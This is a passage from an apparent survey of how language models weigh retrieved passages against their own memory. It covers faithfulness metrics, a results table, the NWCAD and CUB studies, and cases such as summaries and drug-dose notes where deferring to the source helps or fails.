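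$$\text{SF} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{true}} + \text{Acc}_{\text{false}}\big)$$

Despite its name, this measures factuality, because a model loses points for faithfully repeating a false passage. A false passage can't supply a correct answer, so we can't expect the second accuracy to exceed the model's accuracy from memory alone.

One of their datasets, RedditQA, uses real mistakes from Reddit posts. The others mostly use passages that GPT-4o altered. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy on true passages, then on false ones. In the second row, the prompt puts the passage after the question and warns that it may be wrong. In the third, the model answers from memory and from the passage separately, then reasons about which answer to trust.

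| Method | RedditQA | Natural Questions | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with passage | 96.0, 12.5 | 88.7, 10.3 | 96.3, 2.3 |
| Warning about the passage | 91.5, 79.0 | 82.0, 50.0 | 93.7, 26.3 |
| Separate answers, then reasoning | 92.0, 73.9 | 80.3, 51.0 | 82.7, 47.0 |
| No passage | 80.7 | 62.0 | 53.0 |

The warning greatly improved accuracy on false passages but modestly reduced it on true ones, so whether it helps overall depends on how often the passages are false. On Natural Questions, the model gained 39.7 points with false passages and lost 6.7 with true ones. The warning therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than 6.7/(6.7 + 39.7), or about one in seven, of the passages are false. The situated faithfulness score doesn't reflect this threshold because it weights both conditions equally.

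A model also needs some skill to judge a source. Llama 3 8B correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, but a false passage still caused it to name Philadelphia as the city he led for 21 years. Huang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of arguments to prefer the one defending the true answer over the one defending the false answer. Its average score rose from 53.5 to 62.4.

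### Irrelevant and insufficient contexts

A document can also mislead a model without containing a false statement. In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) took questions that models answered correctly and confidently from memory, then added a passage that didn't help. One question was when the United States normalized relations with China. The answer is January 1, 1979, but the passage mentioned only an announcement in 1978. With the passage, the model answered 1978 under ordinary decoding, CAD, AdaCAD and CoCoA. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini also lost accuracy when given unhelpful passages, so the problem isn't limited to small open models.

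Their method, NWCAD, compares the model's predictions with and without the passage at each token. If the two are similar and the model is confident without the passage, NWCAD uses the prediction from memory unchanged. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if the model is confident in that, and a contrastive method if not. NWCAD did best in Tao and Agrawal's controlled tests, but they had chosen the questions so that either the answer from memory or the ordinary answer with the passage was always right, which favours a method that switches between the two. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, NWCAD did no harm on ordinary passages but gained only 0.3 points on false ones.

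Researchers disagree about how a model should respond to an unhelpful passage. Tao and Agrawal reward a model that answers "January 1, 1979" from memory, while PFaithBench would count the same answer as over-answering. Both standards are reasonable, but a method tuned for one will tend to fail the other.

*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods on up to 11 models, using relevant, contradictory and irrelevant contexts. The methods included fine-tuning, prompting, changes to attention heads and two kinds of contrastive decoding. Most couldn't handle all three kinds of context well, and many did better on simple invented facts than on realistic documents. When the context is irrelevant, a model scores well by keeping its original answer, even if that answer was wrong, so the score measures resistance to distraction rather than accuracy.

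### When the source should win

Lee and colleagues defend following the passage because it may contain newer or private information that the model never learned. The case is strongest for summaries and translations, which misreport their source if they silently correct a date. For these tasks, what *ClashEval* counts as bias towards the context is correct behaviour, and relying more on the source is a reasonable default.

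That default doesn't suit every system that reads documents. Wu and colleagues cite reports that Google's AI summaries told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found satirical or mistaken pages. A summary can accurately reflect such a page and still be a bad answer. Following the context also doesn't help when two retrieved documents disagree, or when the context is a stored note that a model got wrong in an earlier session. In a long conversation, coherence boosting could strengthen the model's own early mistakes, since they are part of the distant context.

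The default can fail in a summary too. If a patient's notes list ten times the intended dose of a drug, a summary that repeats the figure without comment is faithful but dangerous. The best summary would report the dose and warn that it looks wrong. CAD is poorly suited to writing that warning because it subtracts the model's prior knowledge, including its knowledge of normal doses.
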